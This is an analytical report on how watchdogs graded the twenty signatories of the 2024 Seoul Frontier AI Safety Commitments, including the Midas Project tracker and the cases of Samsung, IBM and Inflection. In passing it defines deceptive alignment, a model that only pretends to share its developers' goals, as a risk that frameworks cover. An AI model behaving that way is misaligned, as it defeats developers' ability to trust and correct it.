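# Grading the signatories of the Seoul AI safety commitments, from frontier labs to firms without frontier models

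## What the companies signed at Seoul and which of them build frontier models

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Sixteen companies agreed to them on May 21, 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments co-hosted. Four more joined in February 2025, and all twenty agreed to the same text. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, exist to build advanced AI. Others sell phones, chips, cloud services or business software, and one is a state research institute in Abu Dhabi.

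Watchdogs and researchers have since graded these companies, either on the Seoul promises or on similar pledges. The grading criteria rarely fit every company. For example, a firm without an advanced model cannot publish safety tests of one. Whether that should count against the firm depends partly on what it promised, and the Seoul text is less clear about that than it looks.

### The promises

Seoul was the second in a series of international AI summits. Governments signed a declaration about AI risk at the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. At Seoul, the hosts wanted commitments from companies. The main commitment was to publish a *safety framework*, a company's policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

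*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, traces the inspiration for the promised frameworks to those that three leading AI labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already adopted. Firms in quite different businesses then promised to produce something similar.

The text itself, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), arranges eight commitments under three outcomes. Outcome 1 is about managing risk. Each company promises to:

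- I. assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment
- II. set *thresholds*, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close its models come to them
- III. explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds
- IV. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying the model at all
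- V. keep investing in its ability to do all of this

Outcome 2 is about accountability and has a single commitment:

- VI. stick to the first five, and give people inside the company the roles and resources to carry them out

Outcome 3 is about transparency:

- VII. tell the public how it is carrying out the first six
- VIII. explain what part outsiders play in assessing its models, its framework and its record of following that framework

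Before these eight, the text lists "current best practices" that the companies also promise to follow. They include red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), encouraging outsiders to report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do.

The commitments are voluntary and not legally binding, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. In the UK government's press release announcing the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

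The wording also gives companies a lot of discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, qualifying the duty to assess risks before and during training, the use of results from outside evaluators, the role of home governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with those governments. Commitment VII also lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* highlighted this exception at the time. The text does not specify who weighs the secrets against the benefit, so in practice the company does. Under Commitment VIII, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

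A promise to do something "as appropriate" is hard to grade, even when the commitments suit the company, because the grader must first decide what was appropriate. Only the promise to publish a framework has a date and an outcome that anyone can check.

### The clause on model weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Some developers release *open-weight models*, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service such as a website or an app.

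The Seoul text mentions model weights twice. Its list of best practices includes cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", and Commitment III gives "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of a safeguard. Neither passage covers weights that a company has deliberately released. An open-weight developer therefore has to protect its weights only until it releases them, while the developer of a closed model has to keep protecting them.

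This looks deliberate, or at least convenient. In the same press release, Nick Clegg of Meta praised his company's open-source model Llama 3, and Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi said the institute was committed to releasing its language models openly. Neither statement conflicts with the Seoul text, but the text contains no specific requirement for these developers to replace the protection that ends at release. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) points out that China's own AI Safety Commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024, do include a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

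### What counts as frontier AI

The text defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Its references to AI models "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only".

"General-purpose" excludes a program that only recognises faces or only predicts how proteins fold. The rest of the definition is relative. Whether a model is at the frontier depends on what other companies have built, because the definition sets no date, test score or amount of computing power. A company can therefore drop out of the frontier group if it stops improving its models while others advance.

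Under a relative definition, Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi, probably had a frontier model when it agreed to the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but no longer had one by the time its framework was due. In March 2024 it had announced Inflection-2.5, which it said approached the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4. Willison (2024) put the model in the same class as GPT-4, along with models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral. In March 2025 Inflection's chief executive, Sean White, told Tech Brew (2025) that the company would not enter the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million GPUs (the chips that train AI models), although it was still making new models of its own.

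If "match" is taken literally, only a handful of models in the world qualify at any moment, and most of the signatories would never have had one. Hardly anyone described the signatories that way. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, calls all of the first sixteen "frontier-model developers" and gives Samsung as one of its examples. A looser reading, which includes any model in roughly the same class as the best, is closer to how people use the term, but it still excludes several of the twenty signatories.

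### What a firm without a frontier model owes

If the commitments are about frontier models only, a company that has none may have no obligations under them. Commitments I to IV can't be carried out without a frontier model, and the framework is supposed to show how a company develops such models responsibly. Some of the record supports this reading. When the summit closed, the UK government said that "leading AI developers" would publish frameworks about their frontier models, a_phrase that does not obviously describe all sixteen companies. There was also a second document, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), whose signers speak "as technology companies" in general. This broader pledge suggests that the frontier text was meant for a narrower group.

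It can also lead to the opposite conclusion, that signing created a duty even for a company without a frontier model, because such a company could have signed a more suitable document and signed the frontier one anyway. The promise to publish covers "the above organisations", meaning every company on the list, without exception. The press release from the first day said that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" unless they had already done so. In it, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the summit in France.

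Some of those who checked on the companies took this second view. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, held all sixteen original signatories to the promise. Its programme manager, Jimmy Pham, said companies should not profit from the reputation that a safety promise brings and then fail to follow through. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is equally strict and counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honour their commitment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was more cautious. Its public register, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories as having no framework and puts IBM and Samsung in a separate note because both had published something else. The paper's figure of eight matches the register only if IBM and Samsung count as failures.

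Pham's argument about reputation is strong, since the governments presented the length and variety of the list as an achievement. But it shows only that a signatory owes the public some account of itself, not that a phone maker owes the same document as OpenAI.

The most defensible reading is probably a mixture, in which every signatory must publish a framework but the framework has to cover only the company's frontier models. A company with no frontier models could publish a short framework saying that it has none, how it knows this, and what it will do if that changes. Thresholds are useful before a model reaches them, and under commitment II, companies are supposed to monitor how close they are getting, so a firm some way behind the frontier still has something to write down. A firm that never intends to approach the frontier has much less. The text doesn't state any of this explicitly,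 and a grader could defend one of the purer readings instead.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows what the short version might look like. It is a sample policy with blanks to fill in, for developers whose models are well behind the best. The company runs cheap standard tests and treats its model as safe, as far as catastrophic risks go, while three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a set line on tests of general ability such as MMLU, a broad exam in question-and-answer form.
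- It scores well below human experts and leading models on quick tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

Once any of these fails, the company must test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, strengthen its security, and halt development if it cannot put the necessary safeguards in place.

METR's sample uses a fixed line, while the Seoul definition moves with the frontier. The sample's example line is below the best models of early 2024 and stays there unless the company changes it. Most developers cross it within a few years through ordinary progress. In late 2026, even a fairly modest general-purpose model would probably be above that line, though nowhere near the frontier under the Seoul definition.

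### The twenty signatories

The British government added four more companies, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, to the list on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, MLex (2025) reported. 01.AI and MiniMax are Chinese. Until then Zhipu had been the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, according to Singer.

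The table gives each company's main business and whether it trains general-purpose models, which is much easier than training a frontier model. Entries marked "as of 2025" are based on models from that year, and the company's position may have changed since.

| Signatory | Main business | General-purpose models in 2024 | In late 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (US) | Online retail, cloud computing | Yes (Titan, Nova) | Yes, as of 2025 | Closed |
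| Anthropic (US) | AI models | Yes (Claude) | Yes | Closed |
| Cohere (Canada) | AI models for businesses | Yes (Command) | Yes, as of 2025 | Many open for non-commercial use |
| G42 (UAE) | AI and cloud services | Yes (Jais) | Yes, as of 2025 | Open |
| Google (US) | Search, advertising, cloud computing | Yes (Gemini) | Yes | Closed, with smaller open models |
| IBM (US) | Business software and services | Yes (Granite) | Yes, as of 2025 | Open |
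| Inflection AI (US) | Chatbots, AI for businesses | Yes (Inflection-2.5) | Unclear; combines several models | Closed |
| Meta (US) | Social networks, advertising | Yes (Llama) | Yes | Open in 2024 |
| Microsoft (US) | Software, cloud computing | Yes (Phi) | Yes, as of 2025 | Some open, some closed |
| Mistral AI (France) | AI models, data centres | Yes (Mistral Large) | Yes, as of 2025 | Some open, some closed |
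| Naver (South Korea) | Search, online services | Yes (HyperCLOVA X) | Yes, as of 2025 | Closed, with smaller open models |
| OpenAI (US) | AI models | Yes (GPT-4o) | Yes (GPT-6 Astra) | Closed, with a few open models |
| Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | Phones, chips, appliances | Yes (Gauss) | Unclear | Closed |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | State research institute | Yes (Falcon) | Yes, as of 2025 | Open |
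| xAI (US) | AI models | Yes (Grok) | Yes | Closed, with some older models open |
| Zhipu AI (China) | AI models for businesses | Yes (GLM) | Yes, as of 2025 | Some open, some closed |
| 01.AI (China), joined 2025 | AI models in 2024, business data software in 2026 | Yes (Yi) | No | Some open, some closed in 2024 |
| Magic (US), joined 2025 | AI that writes code | Yes, mainly for code | Unclear | Closed |
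| MiniMax (China), joined 2025 | AI models, character chatbots | Yes | Yes (M3) | Open since 2025 |
| NVIDIA (US), joined 2025 | AI chips | Yes (Nemotron) | Yes, as of 2025 | Open |

In 2024 nearly all the signatories trained a general-purpose model, including Samsung and IBM. So the companies that are hard to classify are mostly those whose models were never close to the best, or soon stopped being close. Asking only whether a firm makes AI models would not identify them.

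The clearest change since signing is at 01.AI. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the start-up had reached a billion-dollar valuation thanks to an open-source model and was introducing a larger proprietary one, Yi-Large. It joined the commitments in February 2025 and is still a signatory. The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* reports that 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training large models that same year and switched to those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By 2026 the company was adapting other developers' open-weight models and selling data software to businesses, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*.

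Inflection is harder to classify. Inflection AI's *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* says that the company resumed training with smaller models for businesses. A later summary on thenote.app, which is weak evidence, says it combines several models instead of relying on one of its own. Mistral may be changing too. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that it raised $3.5 billion in September 2026 and shifted its strategy towards data centres. MiniMax has moved in the other direction. The investment firm Activant Capital found that over thirty days MiniMax's M3 model handled almost as much text as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. This shows that M3 is popular, but not necessarily that it is as capable.

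A strict reading of the Seoul definition would include very few companies in late 2026, most obviously OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its president called the model a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). A looser reading would add Meta and xAI. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says these five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

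The same five companies and NVIDIA signed a new pledge on frontier models at the White House in the autumn of 2026, according to *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* (유, 2026) in the Korean outlet Newsway. Signing that pledge is not a safe test of whether a company builds frontier models, because signing the Seoul commitments turned out to be poor evidence that a company had one.

### Rubrics, indicators and "not applicable"

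To grade companies like these, an organisation writes a *rubric*, a fixed set of items with rules for scoring them. Every company gets a score on each item, or *indicator*, such as whether it has published a threshold for biological weapons risk. The rubric also sets how much each indicator counts towards the final grade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria with different weights to assess the frameworks of twelve companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on an earlier American pledge and gave each one a percentage.

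An indicator is *not applicable* when it concerns something the company does not make or do. Several indicators drawn from the Seoul text would be not applicable to some signatories. For example, the best practice on AI-generated audio and images does not apply to a firm whose models only write text, nor does the clause on unreleased weights apply to a firm that trains no models.

The grader then has to decide what to record. A fail penalizes the company for lacking something it had no reason to have, and a pass credits it with a precaution it never took. The grader can also drop the indicator for that company and grade it on the rest, or leave the company out. A grader who thinks that signing created a duty will lean towards failing a firm with no framework, while one who thinks that the duties begin with a frontier model will lean towards dropping the indicators or the firm.

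It can be hard to tell from outside whether an indicator applies to a company. A company that publishes no results of dangerous-capability tests may have no model worth testing, or it may have one and not have disclosed it. Unless the company says which is true, its public record looks the same in both cases.

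## The Seoul Commitment Tracker: one test for all sixteen companies

On February 10, 2025, the day the frameworks were due, Tyler Johnston, the executive director of The Midas Project, announced the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a report card for the sixteen original signatories, on the forum LessWrong. Johnston applied the same test to every company, from OpenAI to Samsung.

The tracker leaves out the four late signatories, which was reasonable because they had only three days to write a framework, while the original sixteen had almost nine months. This seems to be the only allowance for a company's circumstances. The Midas Project's February 19 press release announcing the results mentions no exemption or separate treatment for companies without a frontier model.

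### Verdicts and grades

Each company received two results, one of them a verdict on whether it had kept its promise to set risk thresholds and act on them. The Midas Project split this promise into five components and judged each one fulfilled, partial or unfulfilled. The components probably follow commitments I to V, the five about managing risk.

The other result was a letter grade for quality, on the American school scale where F is a fail.

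The two can differ because a company can keep a promise badly. Suppose a company's framework contains only a promise never to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk of mass harm. This includes a threshold of sorts and a commitment not to cross it, but it names no test or score, so nobody could use it to show that a particular model had crossed the threshold. A grader who only checked that each component was present might pass this framework, while one who graded its quality could mark it down.

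Some observers thought the thresholds were the most important part of the deal. In Computer Weekly's report on the Seoul summit, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, called it vital to reach international agreement on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptable. Such thresholds are of little use if only the company can tell when a model has crossed them.

Escape clauses cause a similar problem. In its framework, Meta promises some security protections only as far as they are "commercially practicable". Google says in its framework that it may not adopt its protocols unless other developers adopt similar ones. Google still got a full pass on the five components, so a clause like this evidently did not rule one out.

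### The results

The verdicts on individual companies come from a mirror copy of the tracker:

| Verdict | Companies |
|---|---|
| Fulfilled | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Partial | Cohere, Meta, Naver, xAI |
| Unfulfilled | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Zhipu |

These counts add up to the total in the press release, which says that ten of the sixteen companies fell short on at least one component and names Meta, xAI and Mistral among them. The ITU gives the same split of six, four and six. Because it took its figures from the tracker, the match is evidence that the mirror has the counts right, but it doesn't show whether The Midas Project judged the companies correctly.

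Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, so the other five companies that fulfilled every component got a B- at best. The press release describes the thresholds for acting on a danger as vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It is more positive about the choice of dangers. Many of the frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, covered dangers that worry safety researchers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act on their own and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

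Six companies got an F. The press release doesn't name them, but they are probably the six with the verdict "unfulfilled". If none of those six got an F, all the Fs went to the other ten companies. Only four of those ten were partial, so at least two companies that had fulfilled every component would have failed on quality. That is possible, since the grade and the verdict are separate, but it would be strange. A partial overlap is easier to imagine, because IBM and Samsung had each published something about AI safety, and a generous grader might have given one of them a D.

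Six of the sixteen companies count as having fulfilled the commitments, but three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks before the summit and only had to keep them up to date. Of the other thirteen, only Amazon, G42 and Microsoft produced a framework that passed on every component. Three out of thirteen is probably a better measure of how much the Seoul promise changed than six out of sixteen.

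### Why signing might be enough

The argument for a single test is that signing is enough to justify grading a company. Once a company publicly promises a document by a certain date, everyone has a reason to check on that date whether the document exists, and they can do so without assessing the company's models.

The signatories also shared the credit. The official page of the UK and Republic of Korea governments introduces them all as "leading AI organisations". Pham's complaint about companies that profit from the reputation of a safety promise arguably applies most strongly to the ones with weaker models. A company with a middling model gained something by appearing on the same list as OpenAI, which was already known as a leading developer. Exempting companies without frontier models would then favour the ones that benefited most from signing.

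Excusing every company that appears to have no frontier model would also make publishing as little as possible the easiest way to avoid a bad grade. Cohere, Meta, Naver and xAI all published frameworks, and The Midas Project marked them down for what was missing. With such exemptions, a company that published nothing could have come out ahead of all four.

This last argument is strong, but it only justifies failing companies that said nothing, not a company that published a short statement saying it had no frontier model. The Seoul text allows for such a statement. The UK and Republic of Korea governments wrote that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", and that a company that changes its approach will explain the change and its reasons in public updates. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reads the commitments as requiring signatories to keep updating their policies.

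A grader could then exempt companies that publish a statement of this kind and fail those that don't. Few companies that sell AI want to tell customers that their model is well behind the best, so a company would be unlikely to make the statement only to escape a grade. A false statement would also be risky for a company whose models anyone can test. The risk would be smaller for a company that keeps its best models for internal use, so the grader would still have to look for signs that the statement was untrue.

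Because the tracker grades only signatories, it awkwardly leaves out companies that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both build much more capable general-purpose models than Samsung does, but in February 2025 only Samsung, of the three, had received a poor public grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave both DeepSeek and Alibaba an F for their safety frameworks that December.

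DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, so the tracker has no promises of theirs to grade. But a company deciding whether to sign the next set may notice that signing and then doing nothing hurts its reputation more than not signing. Fewer companies might then sign, which governments that want long lists of signatories would regret. For everyone else this may be an improvement, since a list of only the companies that intend to act would be more informative.

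### The same mark for Samsung and Mistral

The main objection to the uniform test is that readers learn little from the result about how the failing companies differ. Unlike Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu compete with the leading labs for customers, but all three are rated "unfulfilled" and probably got an F.

Organisations that choose companies by what they build treat the three very differently. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers, including Zhipu under its newer name Z.ai, which scored 1.12 overall, slightly above Meta's 1.10. By the following summer the institute was grading Mistral too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek as the companies that failed overall. Samsung, IBM, Inflection and TII were not among the eight graded in 2025.

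How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A government official deciding whether to believe Samsung's next promise can use the tracker as it stands, because Samsung did not keep its last one in the form it had agreed to. But the tracker would badly mislead someone who wants to know which companies are building dangerous models without a plan. For that reader, Zhipu's missing framework could be a serious gap, while Samsung's hardly matters unless its models improve a great deal.

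The overall result also depends on which companies are counted. The press release says a majority of the companies fell short. Without IBM, Inflection and Samsung, seven of the remaining thirteen fell short, which is still a majority. If a stricter grader also removed TII, it would be six of twelve, exactly half. If the grader kept only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which almost everyone would have placed at or near the frontier at the time, three fulfilled the promise and two partly fulfilled it.

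The finding that most companies broke some part of the promise is fairly robust to removing the obvious misfits, but the finding that six failed outright is not, because all six come from outside the leading group. Mistral and Zhipu are the reason the outright failures can't be dismissed as an artefact of which companies are on the list. Neither could plausibly say that a document about general-purpose AI was irrelevant to its business, although both could argue about whether they "match or exceed" the most advanced models.

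One remedy would be to write commitments that fit each company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* concludes from the earlier American pledge that future commitments should be "appropriately targeted to specific roles of companies". If the Seoul organisers had done this, Samsung might have promised to check the models it puts in its phones, and a grader could have assessed whether it did. This advice is for people drafting commitments, however, and the Midas Project had to work with a text that sixteen companies had already signed.

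The Seoul Commitment Tracker could have kept its uniform verdict but given letter grades more selectively. Because all sixteen companies signed the commitments, a verdict of "unfulfilled" is justified for any that published neither a framework nor an explanation. A quality grade isn't, because those companies had no framework to assess. The F adds no information to the verdict, and it invites readers to compare Samsung's handling of severe risk with Anthropic's. A note such as "no framework, and no known frontier model" would have been more useful, though the grader would have had to judge which companies had such a model.

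Using one test for all sixteen companies spared The Midas Project from ranking their models with incomplete information. Any cutoff based on such a ranking would have drawn objections, because a company just below it could have published nothing without penalty, while one just above it would have got an F for doing the same.

### How seriously to take the grades

In the post announcing the tracker, Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat the report card as "one opinionated take" on the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, on how companies had carried them out. Johnston also asked for corrections.

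The caution applies less to whether a company has published a framework, which anyone can check. Deciding whether a vague paragraph about safeguards counts as "partial" takes judgement, and choosing between a B- and a C takes more. Two careful people could easily disagree by a full letter grade about a framework that names the right dangers but sets unclear thresholds.

The ITU reported that only six firms "had fully met the commitments" and took this as a sign of uneven corporate engagement. It attributed the count to a civil society tracker but did not mention that the tracker's creator considered it a matter of opinion, or that some of the companies that fell short might have had nothing for a framework to cover.

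Despite the six full passes, Johnston's post describes both compliance and quality as much worse than hoped. One hope for voluntary frameworks was that companies would compete on safety to win talent and public trust, but Johnston saw little urgency or rigour. Another was that companies would try out different practices so that governments could later make the best ones law, but Johnston found that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were. In the more diplomatic press release, Johnston called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and urged each signatory to follow through.

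The failing companies do not seem to have changed much. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counted eight signatories as failures, including all three Chinese ones. Two of those three, 01.AI and MiniMax, had signed too late to be in the tracker. That leaves six of the eight, the same number the tracker had listed as unfulfilled nine months earlier. They are probably the same companies, in which case public criticism had not persuaded any of them to comply, whether or not they had competitive models.

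A full pass did not guarantee how a company would behave later either. In July 2026, Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Three of those four had fulfilled every component in the tracker. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a weaker framework does not necessarily break the promise. But the February 2025 verdicts describe documents that may since have changed a good deal, and Johnston had said the tracker would need updating as companies revised their policies.

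The Midas Project has since held OpenAI, one of the six companies graded as fulfilled, to more specific promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including of the danger of losing control of a model, and had not done so. This test suited OpenAI because the company builds frontier models and had made the commitment about its own releases.

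## Samsung, IBM and Inflection: signatories without a frontier model

The Midas Project's tracker lists Samsung, IBM and Inflection as "unfulfilled", but their responses differed. Samsung and IBM each published a document about AI safety in time for the Paris summit, but neither document addresses the severe risks covered by the Seoul commitments. Inflection does not seem to have published anything new, but it already had a safety policy from 2023 that was closer to what the governments wanted than anything Samsung or IBM produced.

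### Samsung's framework for phones and appliances

Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* has two main processes. It covers *on-device AI*, meaning models that run on a phone or household appliance instead of in a data centre.

Samsung plans what data it needs, monitors how it acquires the data, and verifies and registers it. The company keeps written records of its datasets and models, and checks the models for fairness, transparency and accountability.

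The other process is testing. Samsung runs each model through public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and compares the results with those of other models. A red team attacks the model in an isolated environment, by hand and with automated tools. The developers then consider remedies, such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one to deploy, and the evaluation team plans a second assessment.

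This is a sensible process for a phone maker, whose customers are much more likely to encounter an offensive or unreliable assistant than a catastrophe. But the framework doesn't name any severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. It also sets no threshold and no condition under which Samsung would stop developing a model. The option of choosing a safer model comes closest, but no test result triggers it.

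Samsung doesn't explain these omissions. The framework's on-device scope may be the reason, since a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be among the most capable in the world. However, Samsung doesn't state in the framework that it has no frontier model, and the framework doesn't cover any larger models the company might run on servers.

On its *AI Ethics* web page, last updated in June 2026, Samsung says that it joined the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" at the summit and fulfilled it, partly by announcing the safety framework. The page doesn't mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although the UK and Republic of Korea governments list Samsung Electronics among the original signatories.

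This could just be loose wording, since the two documents came out of the same summit. If Samsung did write its framework for the broader pledge, that would explain why the contents would suit almost any technology company. Samsung's other promise would still apply, though. In the copy of the pledge in "The World and Japan" Database (2024), an archive of diplomatic texts, the companies promise to develop AI responsibly in line with several initiatives, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

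### IBM's summary of its existing practices

IBM posted *Trustworthy AI at scale* on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, and began by noting that it had signed the Seoul commitments. It wrote that its governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives", which is a weaker claim than saying it had carried them out.

Most of the post describes things that IBM was already doing. It has a set of ethical principles, internal bodies that apply them, and a programme for tracking where its data and models come from. The most relevant item is a guide to the responsible use of Granite, IBM's family of language models, which the company had published in October 2024. The guide has four steps:

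1. preparing the data
2. training and aligning the model
3. evaluating it and screening it for vulnerabilities
4. improving it in response to feedback

In much of the rest, IBM argues for open AI models, saying that they attract more scrutiny, so people outside the company are more likely to find and fix their flaws. This partly addresses Commitment VIII, on the role of outsiders. IBM also lists safety tools it has given away and research groups it helped found.

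The post contains no thresholds or conditions for halting a model, and IBM gives no reason for leaving them out. The company seems unlikely to have thought that the commitments didn't apply to Granite, because it describes the Granite guide as covering choices "faced by advanced model developers", which suggests that it counted itself as one.

### Inflection's change of direction

Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* dates from October 30, 2023, almost seven months before the Seoul summit. Under the policy, Inflection would make its models larger in stages and check at each stage that they were safe. It could not launch a model that failed its internal tests. The safety team was independent of the product teams and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. Inflection had also begun to investigate whether its models posed a biosecurity risk, and was expanding this work to chemical,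 radiological and nuclear dangers.

The policy still falls short of the Seoul text. Its launch standards mostly cover harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content, and it doesn't define a level of dangerous capability at which Inflection would add safeguards or stop training. But the British government's press release had made an exception for companies that had already published frameworks, and Inflection could have argued that it was one of them, though there is no sign that it did.

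In March 2024, Microsoft licensed Inflection's models and hired much of its staff, a deal that Digital Watch's *Former AI pioneer Inflection now targets enterprise tools* values at $650 million. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* announced that two of the three co-founders were leaving to start a new AI division at Microsoft and that Sean White would become Inflection's chief executive. White says in Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that the company's change of direction began then.

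This was about two months before Inflection agreed to the Seoul commitments. Inflection signed under its new chief executive, when it was already moving away from frontier model development, so it cannot say that its circumstances changed after signing, as a company that left later could.

Inflection later bought three small companies that worked on email, data analysis and automation. It began selling AI that businesses could run on their own premises. According to Digital Watch, White thought existing AI was good enough for most business uses and preferred practical tools to developing complex new systems.

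Yet the company presented itself as a leading AI developer. *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise*, an October 2024 press release, says that Inflection AI "develops one of the world's leading LLMs" (large language models). In March 2025, a month after the deadline for publishing a framework, White described Inflection to Tech Brew as one of seven companies that lead in building frontier models. White also called its new models "state-of-the-art", but dismissed the race to build human-level AI as a distraction. The interview doesn't mention the Seoul promise.

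None of the three companies seems to have explained publicly why it published no framework on severe risks. A grader who wants to excuse them has to supply the reason, which is harder for IBM and Inflection because of how they describe their own models.

### How METR classifies them

METR's register gives no grades and lists IBM and Samsung in a separate note. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published frameworks, takes the same approach. It covers twelve companies and adds in a footnote that others, "such as IBM and Samsung", published similar documents in response to Seoul. Inflection isn't mentioned there, presumably because its policy predates the summit.

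METR is right to keep IBM and Samsung off its main list, since that list is for policies on severe risks. But the boundary between the two categories is less clear than it appears. METR identifies nine common elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA are on the main list but have no capability thresholds. Cohere has only four of the nine elements: protection of weights, safeguards at deployment, accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy.

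On a generous reading, Samsung's framework has about as many elements as Cohere's. Samsung evaluates its models periodically, considers remedies before deploying them, makes a particular team responsible and updates its processes when laws change. Unlike Cohere's framework, Samsung's doesn't cover protecting model weights or deliberate misuse, such as writing malware. These differences are real, but they are a narrow basis for saying that Cohere published a framework and Samsung didn't.

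A separate note is probably the fairest way to handle this, because it records that the two companies responded but doesn't treat their documents as equivalent to the rest. However, people tend to leave out the note when they reduce METR's list to a single number.

### Six non-publishers or eight

Two papers give different counts of the signatories that failed to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, names six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight of the twenty signatories but doesn't name them all.

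IBM and Samsung account for the whole difference. The China paper's source is METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies, all of them Seoul signatories. The other eight of the twenty signatories are IBM, Samsung and the six that Stelling and colleagues name. Stelling and colleagues rated the same twelve companies, so their two groups add up to only eighteen and include neither IBM nor Samsung.

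The wording of the China paper could also mean that the eight are in addition to the three Chinese companies it discusses just before. That would make eleven non-publishers, which is impossible if twelve of the twenty published.

The two papers agree about what each company published and differ only in how they treat IBM and Samsung. The China paper counts them as failures, which gives a failure rate of 40% of all signatories. Stelling and colleagues exclude them, which gives a failure rate of a third of the remaining eighteen. Anyone quoting either rate should say which rule it follows.

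### The count in late 2026

The number of companies with a published safety framework has changed little, if at all. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of these frameworks and in September 2026 still counted twelve companies. This is good evidence that the existing frameworks are still the relevant ones, but weaker evidence that no other company has published one, since the list of twelve may come from earlier surveys.

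| Status in late 2026 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework on severe risks (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published a different kind of safety document (2) | IBM, Samsung |
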